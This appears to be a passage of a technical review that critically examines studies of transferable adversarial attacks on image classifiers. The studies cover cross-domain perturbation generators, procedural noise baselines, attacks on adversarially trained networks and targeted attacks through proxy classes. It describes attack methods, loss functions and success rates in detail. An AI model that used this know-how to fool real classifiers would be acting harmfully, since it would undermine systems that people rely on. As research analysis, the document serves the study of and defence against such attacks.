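Naseer and colleagues don't state how they drew their noise, and noise with most of its values well inside the budget is weaker than noise that moves every pixel by the full amount. But their noise was not unusually weak. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) reports that uniform random noise at ε = 10 changed only 8.2% to 11.5% of labels on four ImageNet networks.

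The more serious problem is that noise has no structure. The early layers of these networks combine neighbouring pixels, so independent changes tend to cancel. If a filter averages nine pixels, random changes of +10 or −10 typically shift the result by about 3, while nine changes of +10 shift it by 10. Outperforming noise may therefore show only that a generator has learned to produce some regular pattern. A better baseline would be a regular pattern made without using any trained network.

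Computer graphics has many such patterns, called procedural noise. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) tested two kinds on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16. Perlin noise blends random slopes across a grid, and here a sine function turned the result into wavy bands. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch. Each pattern needs only four settings, and the same pattern is added to every image.

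They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random and counted errors against the true label. Inception-v3 mislabeled 22.3% of the unaltered images and 27.0% of the images with ordinary random noise added. The median Gabor pattern raised the error rate to 49.1% and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%. The Perlin pattern that worked best on Inception-v3 produced error rates of 73.2% on that model, 86.7% on VGG-19 and 77.4% on ResNet-50. The comparable figures for Naseer and colleagues' best ChexNet generator at ε = 16 are 70.8% on VGG-19 and 56.1% on ResNet-50.

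That comparison favours Perlin noise, because the pattern was the best of 1,000 on another ImageNet network. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) provide a comparison without any selection in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*. They tested 1,000 random Gabor patterns at ε = 12 and, like Naseer and colleagues, measured the fooling rate. Tsuzuku and Sato also measured the fooling rate, for a single wave at ε = 10, but they chose its frequency using tests on the same networks they attacked. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tested Worley noise, which shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest of a set of random points. The table compares these patterns with the comics generator trained against ChexNet, which had the highest fooling rates of the three on both networks at ε = 10 and 16.

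| Perturbation | Budget | Measure | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics generator, ChexNet surrogate | 10 | Fooling rate | 48.5% | 33.7% |
| Single wave, Tsuzuku and Sato | 10 | Fooling rate | 53.3% (VGG-16) | 40.1% |
| Median Gabor pattern, Co and colleagues | 12 | Fooling rate | 55.5% | 46.8% |
| Comics generator, ChexNet surrogate | 10 | Error rate | 54.2% | 40.7% |
| Worley noise, Yan and colleagues | About 10 | Error rate | 56.0% | Not given |
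| Comics generator, ChexNet surrogate | 16 | Error rate | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| Selected Perlin pattern, Co and colleagues | 16 | Error rate | 86.7% | 77.4% |

Interpolating the comics generator's results to ε = 12 gives fooling rates of about 55% on VGG-19 and 40% on ResNet-50. A typical random Gabor pattern did as well on VGG-19 and better on ResNet-50. Part of the difference on ResNet-50 is probably because different trained copies of an architecture vary in their sensitivity to noise. On ResNet-50, the Gabor pattern beat the random noise tested in its own paper by 21 percentage points, and the generator beat the noise in its paper by about 19.

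*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the one direct comparison of both kinds of attack on the same networks, and the two were about equally effective. The paper's own attack uses no surrogate. It blurs an image slightly, adds a tiled pattern of concentric circles and limits the total change to the perturbation budget. At ε = 10, it succeeded on an average of 38.85% of images across nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Generators trained with the 2019 method on ImageNet photographs averaged 29.90% with a VGG-19 surrogate and 36.96% with ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 generator did better than the circles on five of the nine classifiers, and the circles' higher average comes mostly from a few large leads, such as 64.95% to 38.82% on one car classifier.

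Some regular patterns work less well. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the circles with fine detail from four real photographs, the average success rate over ten ImageNet networks at ε = 16 fell from 88.67% to between 26% and 39%. They chose the circles and their density by testing ImageNet networks, so a procedural baseline can also contain hidden information about the targets.

A fair comparison would test the ChexNet generators and the procedural patterns on the same trained networks and images, with the same budget and measure of success. The researchers would draw the patterns at random, or choose them using a network they don't attack, and report the spread over many draws. They could also randomly shift the waves that make up the generator's perturbations while keeping the strength of each frequency. If the shifted versions fooled the networks on as many images, the attack's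 success would come from its general texture. Training a generator against a DenseNet-121 with random weights would show how much ChexNet's training contributes.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

The 2019 paper's claim of a shared "adversarial solution space" rests largely on a different experiment. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack by including adversarial examples in its training data. Naseer and colleagues attacked three ImageNet networks trained this way, with the adversarial examples supplied by other networks. They used an ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table shows attack success rates on 1,000 photographs at ε = 16 for two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. TI-DIM is a strong earlier attack that builds a separate perturbation for each image.

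| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 69.2% | 37.4% |
| Generator, paintings | 99.8% | 64.8% |
| Generator, paintings, smoothed | 97.6% | 75.9% |
| Generator, comics | 99.8% | 23.3% |
| Generator, comics, smoothed | 93.4% | 42.8% |
| Generator, ImageNet | 97.5% | 36.4% |
| Generator, ImageNet, smoothed | 90.5% | 68.9% |

The paintings generator did much better than TI-DIM on both networks. Naseer and colleagues report average "absolute" gains over TI-DIM of 46.6% on ordinary networks and 86.5% on adversarially trained ones. Recomputing the averages from the individual results shows that these are relative gains, and that the absolute gains are about 32 and 38 percentage points. The improvement is still large, but all of it was measured in the image-shift setting.

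The smoothed comics generator's success rates on the three adversarially trained networks are 60.3%, 58.8% and 42.8%, identical to those listed for TI-DIM with a ResNet-152 surrogate, so one row is probably a copying error. The results also depend heavily on the test. The unsmoothed paintings generator raised the same three networks' error rates by 33 to 39 points at ε = 16 on the set of 5,000 photographs, but its success rates on the set of 1,000 were 65% to 75%. Naseer and colleagues don't explain the gap.

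Training the generator for longer had opposite effects on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. As the paintings generator trained longer, it fooled the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 more often and the adversarially trained copy less often. Applying a three-pixel-wide blur to the generator's output weakened the attack on ordinary networks and strengthened it on adversarially trained ones. Wider blurs were less effective against both.

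Naseer and colleagues conclude that the solution space is shared between architectures "and even across distinct data domains". They reason that a generator trained against ordinary networks becomes less effective against adversarially trained ones because it gradually converges on the kind of perturbation those networks were trained on. They may well be right about architectures, but the result doesn't establish anything about data domains, since the surrogate and all the targets learned from ImageNet. They also take the result as a sign that ordinary and adversarially trained networks rely on different features, which fits poorly with a single space that covers all models.

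A simpler explanation is spatial frequency, or how quickly a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, studied the same adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. They limited an attack to about the lowest 18% of frequency components, which made it transfer better to the hardened network but not from one ordinary network to another. Keeping the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen components worked less well, so the benefit came from the low frequencies and not just from searching fewer components. Their experiments used no paintings, comics or other images from other domains.

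Co and colleagues found the same tendency in patterns generated without using a network. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, the correlation between a Gabor pattern's wavelength and the error rate it caused was 0.90. They suggest that adversarial training had exposed the network mostly to high-frequency perturbations and left it vulnerable to lower-frequency ones.

This would account for both 2019 findings. Blurring removes high frequencies, and examples in the paper's supplement show that a generator's patterns are smoother early in training and gain strong local detail later. Frequency may also explain why paintings worked so much better than photographs as training images for attacks on the hardened network. The gap between those two generators was 28 points before smoothing and 7 points after, which we would expect if the paintings generator produced smoother patterns. Naseer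 and colleagues didn't measure the frequencies in their perturbations, so this explanation is untested for their generators.

The generators had an advantage that frequency alone may not explain. Against the same three hardened networks at ε = 16, the smoothed paintings generator succeeded on 76% to 85% of images, while the coarser circle patterns used by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 48% to 62%, although the test images differed. They also attacked three networks that had undergone a stronger form of adversarial training, which the 2019 paper doesn't cover. The circles raised those networks' error rate by only 5 or 6 points, and an attack built on four ImageNet surrogates raised it by 3 or 4. Adversarial training can evidently remove much of the weakness these attacks exploit, even when attacker and target share a dataset.

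### Which version of the claim the results support

The ChexNet experiment supports the weak version of the common-space claim, that some attacks work across domains. The attacks beat noise on three architectures at every budget, though only narrowly on two of them when the generator trained on X-rays at ε = 10. This support is limited because ChexNet started from ImageNet weights, so it was not entirely unrelated to the target's data. Patterns made without any surrogate did about as much damage, so the experiment doesn't show that the X-ray model contributed anything specific.

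Naseer and colleagues didn't compare the perturbations that fool ChexNet with those that fool ImageNet networks, so we can't tell from the fooling rates whether models from different domains share many adversarial directions. They also didn't test whether one set of perturbations fools models from any domain, since they attacked only ImageNet classifiers.

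## Do attacks transfer when two datasets share no images or classes?

Attacks can transfer between networks that share no training images, and even between those with no classes in common. When the data differ, causing any wrong label is usually only a little harder, but causing a particular wrong label is much harder and often fails unless the attacker's data include something similar to the chosen class. The evidence comes from experiments that control the data more closely than the 2019 ChexNet test, which changed the kind of image, the classes and usually the architecture at once.

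### A universal perturbation computed without images

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, computed universal perturbations from a trained network alone. Their method starts with a random pattern δ and feeds it into the network by itself, without a photograph. It measures the mean activation at each convolutional layer, which is how strongly the layer's filters respond on average, and adjusts δ to minimise

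−log(m₁(δ) × m₂(δ) × … × m_K(δ)),

where m_i is the mean activation at layer i and K is the number of layers. After each step, the method trims the pattern to ε = 10. Because the formula multiplies the activations, a weak response at one layer holds back the whole product, so the pattern has to excite every layer. When someone adds the pattern to a photograph, the filters respond to it so strongly that they pass on less information about the photograph. The method isn't completely free of data, since Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of each pattern to keep.

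These patterns fooled the ImageNet networks used to make them on 44% to 82% of images. Mopuri and Garg then tested the patterns on networks trained on Places-205, a dataset of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The table shows how many percentage points the fooling rate changed for their patterns and for the ordinary universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Network | Data-free pattern, rate on ImageNet | Data-free pattern, change on Places-205 | Ordinary pattern, change on Places-205 |
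|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80.92% | 18.59 | 30.05 |
| VGG-16 | 47.10% | 3.96 | 18.89 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.44% | 6.10 | 24.50 |

Mopuri and Garg take the smaller changes as a sign that data-free patterns transfer better. But they report only the size of each change, and a fooling rate that starts low can't fall as far. If their ordinary pattern matched its published rate of 78.30% on VGG-16, a fall of 18.89 points would leave it at about 59% on the Places-205 version of that network. The data-free pattern could have reached at most 51%, so the ordinary pattern would still be the stronger attack. They also give no noise baseline for the Places-205 networks. The large change for the CaffeNet pattern may be partly due to architecture, because they tested it on AlexNet, a slightly different network.

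These experiments cover both settings that the 2019 paper later used. Moving a pattern from an ImageNet network to a Places-205 network fits the full cross-domain setting, since the attacker uses nothing from the target's dataset. For the image-shift setting, Mopuri and Garg computed ordinary universal perturbations from Places-205 photographs against ImageNet networks. These fooled CaffeNet on 73.09% of ImageNet images but GoogLeNet on only 28.17%.

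In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer and colleagues say they demonstrate domain-invariant adversarial examples "for the first time". They cite Fast Feature Fool, but their comparison of earlier methods incorrectly marks it as having no cross-domain attack. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, because their attack went from chest X-rays to photographs and across architectures. In Fast Feature Fool, Mopuri and Garg used ImageNet and Places-205, which both consist of photographs, and kept the architecture the same or nearly the same. In the reviews NeurIPS published, the reviewers questioned the 2019 paper's originality because it borrowed the relativistic loss, but none of them mentioned Fast Feature Fool.

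### Dividing ImageNet into separate datasets

In a more controlled test, reported in the supplement to the 2019 paper, Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each. Networks trained on different sets therefore shared neither classes nor pretrained weights. The results appear only in a graph, where attacks trained with the relativistic loss transfer to unseen classes better than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The paper doesn't say how the classes were divided. ImageNet has more than 110 dog breeds, so unless similar classes were kept together, both sets probably contained many of them.

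*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) directly measured how training on separate images affects transfer. The researchers built two datasets, A and B, each with 15 broad classes made from narrower ImageNet classes. Ten of the broad classes appear in both datasets but contain different kinds of object. For example, the birds in A include jays and magpies, and those in B include robins and chickadees. The two datasets therefore share no images.

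They compared two targeted attacks at ε = 16. The first is a standard momentum attack, which pushes the surrogate's final output towards the chosen class. The second works mainly on the surrogate's internal activations. For each class and each of several layers, they trained a small network to judge from the activations whether an image belongs to that class. The strongest version of the attack then maximises

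(1/5) Σ_l [p(t | f_l(x + δ)) + η ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖] − γH.

Here t is the chosen class, f_l(x) denotes the activations at layer l, and p is the small network's probability for class t. H is the surrogate's cross-entropy for class t, and η and γ are small weights. The second term rewards moving the activations away from their original values. The sum runs over five layers.

The table shows the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. Error is the share of images given any wrong label. The target labelled every image correctly before the attack. Dataset C has 20 broad classes.

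| Surrogate's data | Target's data | Momentum attack, error | Momentum attack, targeted | Feature attack, error | Feature attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 33.5% | 21.4% | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| A | B | 37.8% | 11.7% | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| A | A | 29.9% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 77.8% |
| B | A | 34.8% | 11.4% | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| All of ImageNet | B | 16.4% | 3.3% | 48.8% | 36.3% |
| All of ImageNet | A | 12.6% | 2.7% | 47.8% | 37.5% |
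| A | All of ImageNet | 29.2% | 0.9% | 59.3% | 12.6% |
| B | All of ImageNet | 32.0% | 1.0% | 61.3% | 12.2% |
| C | All of ImageNet | 35.3% | 2.7% | 81.1% | 23.9% |

When the target was trained on B, switching the surrogate's training data from B to A reduced the feature attack's targeted success by 15 points, but the target's error by only 5. With the momentum attack, the same switch reduced targeted success by almost half, while error rose slightly.

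The rise in error probably comes from the choice of test images. Inkawhich and colleagues took them from the surrogate's dataset, so in the A-to-B test the target had to classify jays and magpies after learning about birds from robins and chickadees. Without any attack, the DenseNet-121 trained on B correctly labelled 95.5% of B's images in the shared classes, but only 87.9% of A's. Even the images from A that it got right were probably closer to a decision boundary than B's were. The error rates for separate datasets may therefore understate how much transfer was lost.

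Sharing images did not guarantee good transfer. The feature attack from a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, which includes the target's training images, reached 36.3% targeted success on the network trained on B, compared with 63.1% from the surrogate trained on A. Removing the cross-entropy term raised the ImageNet surrogate's success to 45.5%, which Inkawhich and colleagues attribute to the very different decision boundaries of a 1,000-class and a 15-class network. Similar classes seem to have mattered more here than shared images, although the researchers also chose the attack's layers separately for the two kinds of surrogate.

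Attacks from a 15-class surrogate on the full ImageNet network had the lowest targeted success. The test was strict, because an attack aimed at "dog" counted only if the network classified the image as one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class. The surrogate trained on C did better on both measures. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of classes, but C also contains different classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more classes.

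### Using a proxy when the chosen class is missing

When the surrogate lacks the class that the attacker wants the target to choose, the attacker needs a substitute. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, find one in two steps:

1. Run unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes through the target and record the labels it gives them. The resulting table, which they call a class correspondence matrix, might show that the target often labels lizards as snakes.
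2. To make the target see a snake, perturb the image so that the surrogate sees a lizard. Lizard is then the proxy class for snake.

The first step requires some queries to the target, but the attacker sends only clean images and needs only the top label for each. The attacker may not need to repeat this step for each target, because the matrices looked much the same for three architectures trained on the same data. Many of the links are also easy to guess.

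Inkawhich and colleagues made 30 broad classes from ImageNet and divided them between surrogate and target in two ways. In Test 1, the surrogate and target have different but related classes, such as house cats and big cats, or small and large vehicles. In Test 2, the surrogate has all the dogs, and the target has all the cats and road vehicles. They attacked six target architectures using two surrogates together at ε = 16, choosing the pairs with the strongest links in the matrix.

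Several labels had two proxies, so the proxy can vary while the requested label stays the same. The table gives the feature attack's average results for those labels.

| Test | Requested label | Proxy | Error | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 | Beetle | Other insect | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% |
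| 1 | Crab | Turtle | 62.3% | 25.1% |
| 1 | Crab | Fish | 61.3% | 25.0% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Boat | 48.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 2 | Spider | Beetle | 50.7% | 27.8% |
| 2 | Fungus | Crab | 55.7% | 8.8% |
| 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% |

In Test 1, targeted success for the other pairs ranged from 69.2% for dogs, using spaniels as the proxy, to 8.9% for clothing, using musical instruments. The dog result counts either of two dog classes as a success. The success rate was 56.5% for snakes using lizards and 54.1% for big cats using house cats, but only 13.7% for monkeys using weasels and their relatives. In Test 2, the remaining pairs ranged from 24.3% for weasels and their relatives, using monkeys, to 8.2% for clothing. The momentum attack never exceeded 13.8% in either test.

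An attack that caused 60% error and spread its mistakes evenly over the 14 wrong labels would produce the requested label about 4% of the time. The weakest pairs are therefore close to what an attack would achieve without aiming at a particular label. But real mistakes are not spread evenly. Turtles and fish have little in common, yet both led to "crab" on 25% of images, perhaps because the targets tend to give that label to disturbed images. Testing the same label with an unrelated proxy would show whether this is the reason.

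The results for large vehicles are the clearest evidence that the choice of proxy matters. In Test 1, changing the proxy from small vehicles to boats reduced error by about a fifth but cut targeted success from 65.3% to 2.1%. The target model had confused boats with large vehicles on clean images, so a strong link in the matrix is not enough for an attack to work. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a strong link is necessary, but they attacked only strongly linked pairs, so they didn't test this.

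Success also depended heavily on the starting image. When the attack targeted "snake" through lizards, it succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. For "beetle" through insects, success ranged from 51% on terriers to 16% on fungi.

Perturbations that failed at first could still help an attacker who could query the target. For the weasel group, the feature attack alone succeeded on 24% of images. Refining the perturbation with 1,000 queries per image raised the rate to 81%, compared with 30% for the same query method without the transferred starting point. The surrogate evidently provided useful information about which way to move the image.

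### From ImageNet objects to Places365 scenes

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene. Their surrogates were three ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. Of the 20 class pairs they tested, eight used a class found in both datasets, such as "fountain", and twelve used related classes, such as "mountain tent" in ImageNet and "campsite" in Places365.

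The feature attack caused at least 75% error for every pair, but targeted success varied far more. Among shared classes, it ranged from 20.9% for barns to 80.8% for shoe shops. Among classes the datasets don't share, it was 59.5% for campsites and 55.3% for bedchambers, which were targeted through four-poster beds. It was only 6.6% for hot springs, targeted through geysers, and 12.7% for lighthouses, targeted through beacons, although "lighthouse" and "beacon" mean almost the same thing. Even these low rates are far above the roughly 0.2% expected if the errors were spread evenly over 364 wrong labels.

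The error rates are higher than in the two smaller tests, although the datasets seem further apart. Networks with 365 finely divided classes may be easier to push into some error, and surrogates trained on 1,000 classes may have learned more features that the target also uses. The momentum attack caused more than 53% error for every pair but rarely produced the requested label. Without a noise or procedural baseline, we can't tell how much of this error required a trained surrogate.

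### Other tests with mismatched data

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, kept the classes the same and changed the source of the images. They collected separate datasets from Bing and Google for three tasks, including telling cats from dogs, and fine-tuned three architectures on each. Changing the image source reduced the attacks' success, but changing the architecture reduced it much more. The Bing and Google datasets may share some images, since the researchers describe removing duplicates only within each dataset. They also allowed perturbations of up to 30% of the pixel range, far larger than the limits in the other experiments here.

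More recent work doesn't always distinguish between changing the attacked images and changing the surrogate's training data. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors of manipulated faces at ε = 9. When the surrogate and target were different detectors, a standard iterative attack succeeded on 89.8% of images from one dataset and 66.7% from another. Serrano and colleagues call the second case "cross-dataset" and conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution. But they trained every surrogate and target on the first dataset, FaceForensics++, so they tested the effect of changing the attacked images, not the surrogate's training data.

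Wang and colleagues point to ICE, a method that trains one surrogate across several datasets so that it learns patterns they share. ICE is a way to make attacks transfer better, whereas the 2020 experiment measured how much transfer is lost when the data differ.

### Why targeted success falls faster

The table compares the feature attack under closer and more distant conditions. The last two rows are averages over the pairs that Inkawhich and colleagues tested in 2021. These comparisons are less controlled than those in the first two rows because the labels differ between conditions.

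| Change in conditions | Error | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Same data to no shared images, target trained on B | 81.8% to 77.0% | 78.5% to 63.1% |
| Same data to no shared images, target trained on A | 80.9% to 74.4% | 77.8% to 56.2% |
| Related classes (Test 1) to less related classes (Test 2) | 63.5% to 54.5% | 32.5% to 21.1% |
| Shared classes to related classes, Places365 | 88.8% to 83.7% | 43.7% to 26.4% |

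Targeted success fell faster in every row, probably because disrupting a network's features in almost any way can cause an error, while producing a chosen label requires features that the target associates with that label. Another possible explanation is that targeted attacks are harder, so anything that weakens an attack affects them first. But that does not easily explain the results for large vehicles, where changing the proxy nearly eliminated targeted success while the attack still caused 60% error.

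Targeted success is therefore better evidence that two networks rely on similar features, and the ChexNet experiment measured only untargeted success. The 2021 results suggest that networks with different classes share some features an attacker can use, but that these features depend on the classes. That fits poorly with the idea that a single set of perturbations works on any network. All of these experiments used ordinary photographs, and most used subsets of ImageNet. It would be hard to find a plausible proxy class for domains as different as photographs and chest X-rays.

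## Do newer attack generators reach unfamiliar datasets better?

Newer generators lower the accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers much more than the 2019 method does, but they barely affect a classifier of house numbers. Most of the improvement came in 2021 and 2022, when researchers began training generators to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features instead of its class scores. The gains from later generators look smaller when compared with the best 2022 versions, which most later papers left out of their comparisons.

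### From class scores to intermediate features

The 2019 method's relativistic loss lowers the surrogate's score for one of the surrogate's classes. An aircraft classifier has no goldfinch class, so there is no particular reason to expect that a perturbation that stops an ImageNet network from recognizing a goldfinch will also make the aircraft classifier mistake one airliner for another. The middle layers of a network respond to textures, shapes and parts of objects, which classifiers with different labels may all use. Attacks on these layers also transferred best between the ImageNet subsets in the previous section.

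Nakka and Salzmann applied this idea to generators in 2021. Their generator maximises the squared distance between the clean and altered images' features at one middle layer. A year later, Zhang and colleagues published Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA), which tries to change the pattern of the features and ignores their overall strength. If f(x) is the list of activations that image x produces at the chosen layer, BIA's generator minimises the cosine similarity

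cos(f(x′), f(x)) = f(x′) · f(x) / (‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(x)‖).

Suppose a clean image produces the activations (3, 4, 0). If the altered image produces (6, 8, 0), every active feature is twice as strong. BIA's loss doesn't improve, because the cosine similarity is still 1, but Nakka and Salzmann's loss does, because the squared distance has grown from 0 to 25. If the altered image produces (3, 0, 4), the similarity drops to 9/25, or 0.36, because the third feature now responds instead of the second. At (0, 0, 5) the similarity reaches 0, which is the lowest possible value because the activations BIA uses in VGG-16 can't be negative.

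The best layer depends on the target. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a shallow layer worked best against simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, a middle layer against datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, and a deep layer against other ImageNet networks. Zhang and colleagues infer that low-level features are more alike across domains than high-level ones. But they justify their choice of layer with results on the target datasets, which an attacker would never see under their own rules.

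### Random normalisation and attention

BIA has two optional additions. Random normalisation prepares the generator for datasets with different brightness and contrast. It changes both the clean and the altered image before they reach the surrogate:

RN(x) = σ (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that ImageNet networks use to standardise their input, and μ′ and σ′ are random numbers. The surrogate's standardisation then subtracts μ and divides by σ, which leaves (x − μ′)/σ′. With pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1, σ′ averages 0.75, while ImageNet's σ is about 0.225. The surrogate therefore typically receives the picture and the perturbation at about 30% of the usual contrast, so the generator has to find changes that affect the surrogate even when they are faint.

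With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ordinary data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes) weakened the attack, raising average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 58.71% to 62.29%. Random normalisation instead lowered it to 47.78%. Here too, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings after testing them on the target datasets. They settled on an average of 0.5 for μ′, which is also the mean that four of the target classifiers use.

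The other addition, "domain-agnostic attention", gives more weight to some parts of the picture. It averages the layer's C feature maps at each position,

A = |Σ_i f_i(x)| / C,

and multiplies the clean and altered features by A before comparing them. A position with twice the average activation counts four times as much in the dot product. The reasoning is that a single feature map may respond to the background, while the average of many usually highlights the main object, even one the surrogate never learned to name. For a photograph of a car, the average from VGG-16 looked much like the average from a network trained to classify cars.

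Zhang and colleagues also examined the blocks of a trained generator. The first blocks shrink the image and pick out distinctive features, the middle blocks suppress or reverse those features, and the last blocks rebuild a full-sized picture. On a photograph of a Boeing 747, generators trained with either addition responded more strongly to the body of the aircraft and less to the background than plain BIA did. These observations come from a few pictures, so they suggest a mechanism but don't establish it.

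### The seven-dataset test

Zhang and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet photographs against ImageNet surrogates, then attacked classifiers for seven other datasets at ε = 10. This is the full cross-domain setting, although the bird, car and aircraft classifiers use backbones pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Each of the last three rows is an average over three classifiers.

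| Dataset | No attack | 2019 method | BIA | BIA with attention | BIA with random normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | 93.78% | 66.41% | 57.38% | 55.16% | 52.81% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 classes) | 74.27% | 32.37% | 22.47% | 21.71% | 20.82% |
| STL-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 77.59% | 72.91% | 69.45% | 70.00% | 67.55% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.03% | 92.17% | 90.44% | 91.76% | 88.03% |
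| Birds (200 species) | 86.9% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Cars (196 models) | 93.6% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 47.7% | 48.9% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 92.1% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 34.7% | 38.2% |

BIA beat the 2019 method on every dataset, but by much more on birds, cars and aircraft. Average accuracy on those three fell from 90.85% to 51.07% with plain BIA and to 40.65% with attention. On SVHN, plain BIA lowered accuracy by less than six points. These differences are mostly larger than the variation between training runs. Over five runs of plain BIA, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and at most 1.9 points on the one classifier tested for each of birds, cars and aircraft.

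The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the method. The next table gives average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft for each surrogate, followed by plain BIA's results on two of the simpler datasets.

| Surrogate | 2019 method | BIA | BIA with attention | BIA on CIFAR-10 | BIA on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.9% | 51.1% | 40.7% | 57.4% | 90.4% |
| VGG-19 | 63.6% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% | 88.9% |
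| ResNet-152 | 57.4% | 47.1% | 41.6% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.9% | 29.2% | 20.8% | 72.0% | 86.1% |

DenseNet-169 was by far the best surrogate for attacking bird, car and aircraft classifiers but the worst for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR classifiers resemble VGG networks, which probably helped the VGG surrogates there. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, switching from the 2019 method to plain BIA gained only five points. Training a generator against all four networks at once lowered accuracy on one bird classifier to 29.15%, compared with 52.99% for VGG-16 alone, but accuracy on SVHN was still 85.85%.

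Zhang and colleagues compare BIA only with other attacks that use a surrogate, so their results don't show how much damage noise or a regular pattern would do. The tiled circles described earlier, with an average success rate of 38.85%, provide a rough baseline. Both papers apparently tested the same nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, because their results for the 2019 method agree closely. Plain BIA succeeded on about 44% of images with VGG-16 as the surrogate, only slightly better than the circles, and on about 35% with VGG-19, slightly worse. With attention, the rates were about 55% and 53%, and DenseNet-169 reached about 77%, so those attacks evidently learned something useful from the surrogate.

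### Starting from birds instead of ImageNet

Transfer also works from a narrow dataset to a broad one. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues trained generators on 5,794 bird photographs, with a ResNet-50 bird classifier as the surrogate. Plain BIA lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks from 74.17% to 44.15%, and BIA with attention lowered it to 37.15%. On car and aircraft classifiers, the bird-trained plain BIA generator left accuracies of 68.25% and 57.90%, compared with about 70% and 54% for the ImageNet generator trained against VGG-16.

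The bird generator did much worse on CIFAR-10, where it left accuracy at 82.62%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a large dataset such as ImageNet. But the bird experiment also changed the surrogate's architecture and the subject of the photographs. If the researchers kept their usual single pass in batches of 16, the experiment also cut training steps from about 75,000 to about 360. Training on 5,794 ImageNet photographs with the original surrogate would isolate the effect of dataset size.

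### Frequency bands and language

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, built on BIA by separating images into low, medium and high frequencies, which correspond to coarse, medium and fine patterns. They assume that medium frequencies carry information that means the same in every domain, while low and high frequencies carry domain-specific details. During training, they randomly alter each image's low and high frequencies and add a second loss that pushes the clean and altered images' medium-frequency features apart and pulls their other features together.

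With VGG-16 as the surrogate, combining the altered images with the new loss lowered average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft to 44.05%, from 51.07% with plain BIA. Either change alone produced most of that drop, with accuracy falling to 46.24% for the altered images and 45.36% for the new loss.

It is less clear whether the choice of frequencies matters. The training step scales low and high frequencies by at most 1%, and also adds random noise to every frequency, including the medium ones it is supposed to preserve. Randomising all frequencies gave 47.24%. If that version left out the new loss, the fair comparison is with 46.24%, a difference of one point.

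Yang and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their comparison with earlier generators left out BIA's two optional additions. Two years earlier, BIA had reached 40.65% with attention and 43.17% with random normalisation, using the same surrogate, budget and target datasets. Both versions also did at least as well as FACL-Attack against ImageNet networks.

*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* introduces PDCL-Attack, which adds guidance from CLIP. Its generator lowers the same cosine similarity as BIA's, and also moves CLIP's representation of the altered image towards the name of an unrelated class and away from the name of the true one. The paper reports a gain of 4.65 points over GAMA, an earlier generator that also used CLIP. The new loss contributed 1.87 points, and learning the wording around each class name contributed the rest.

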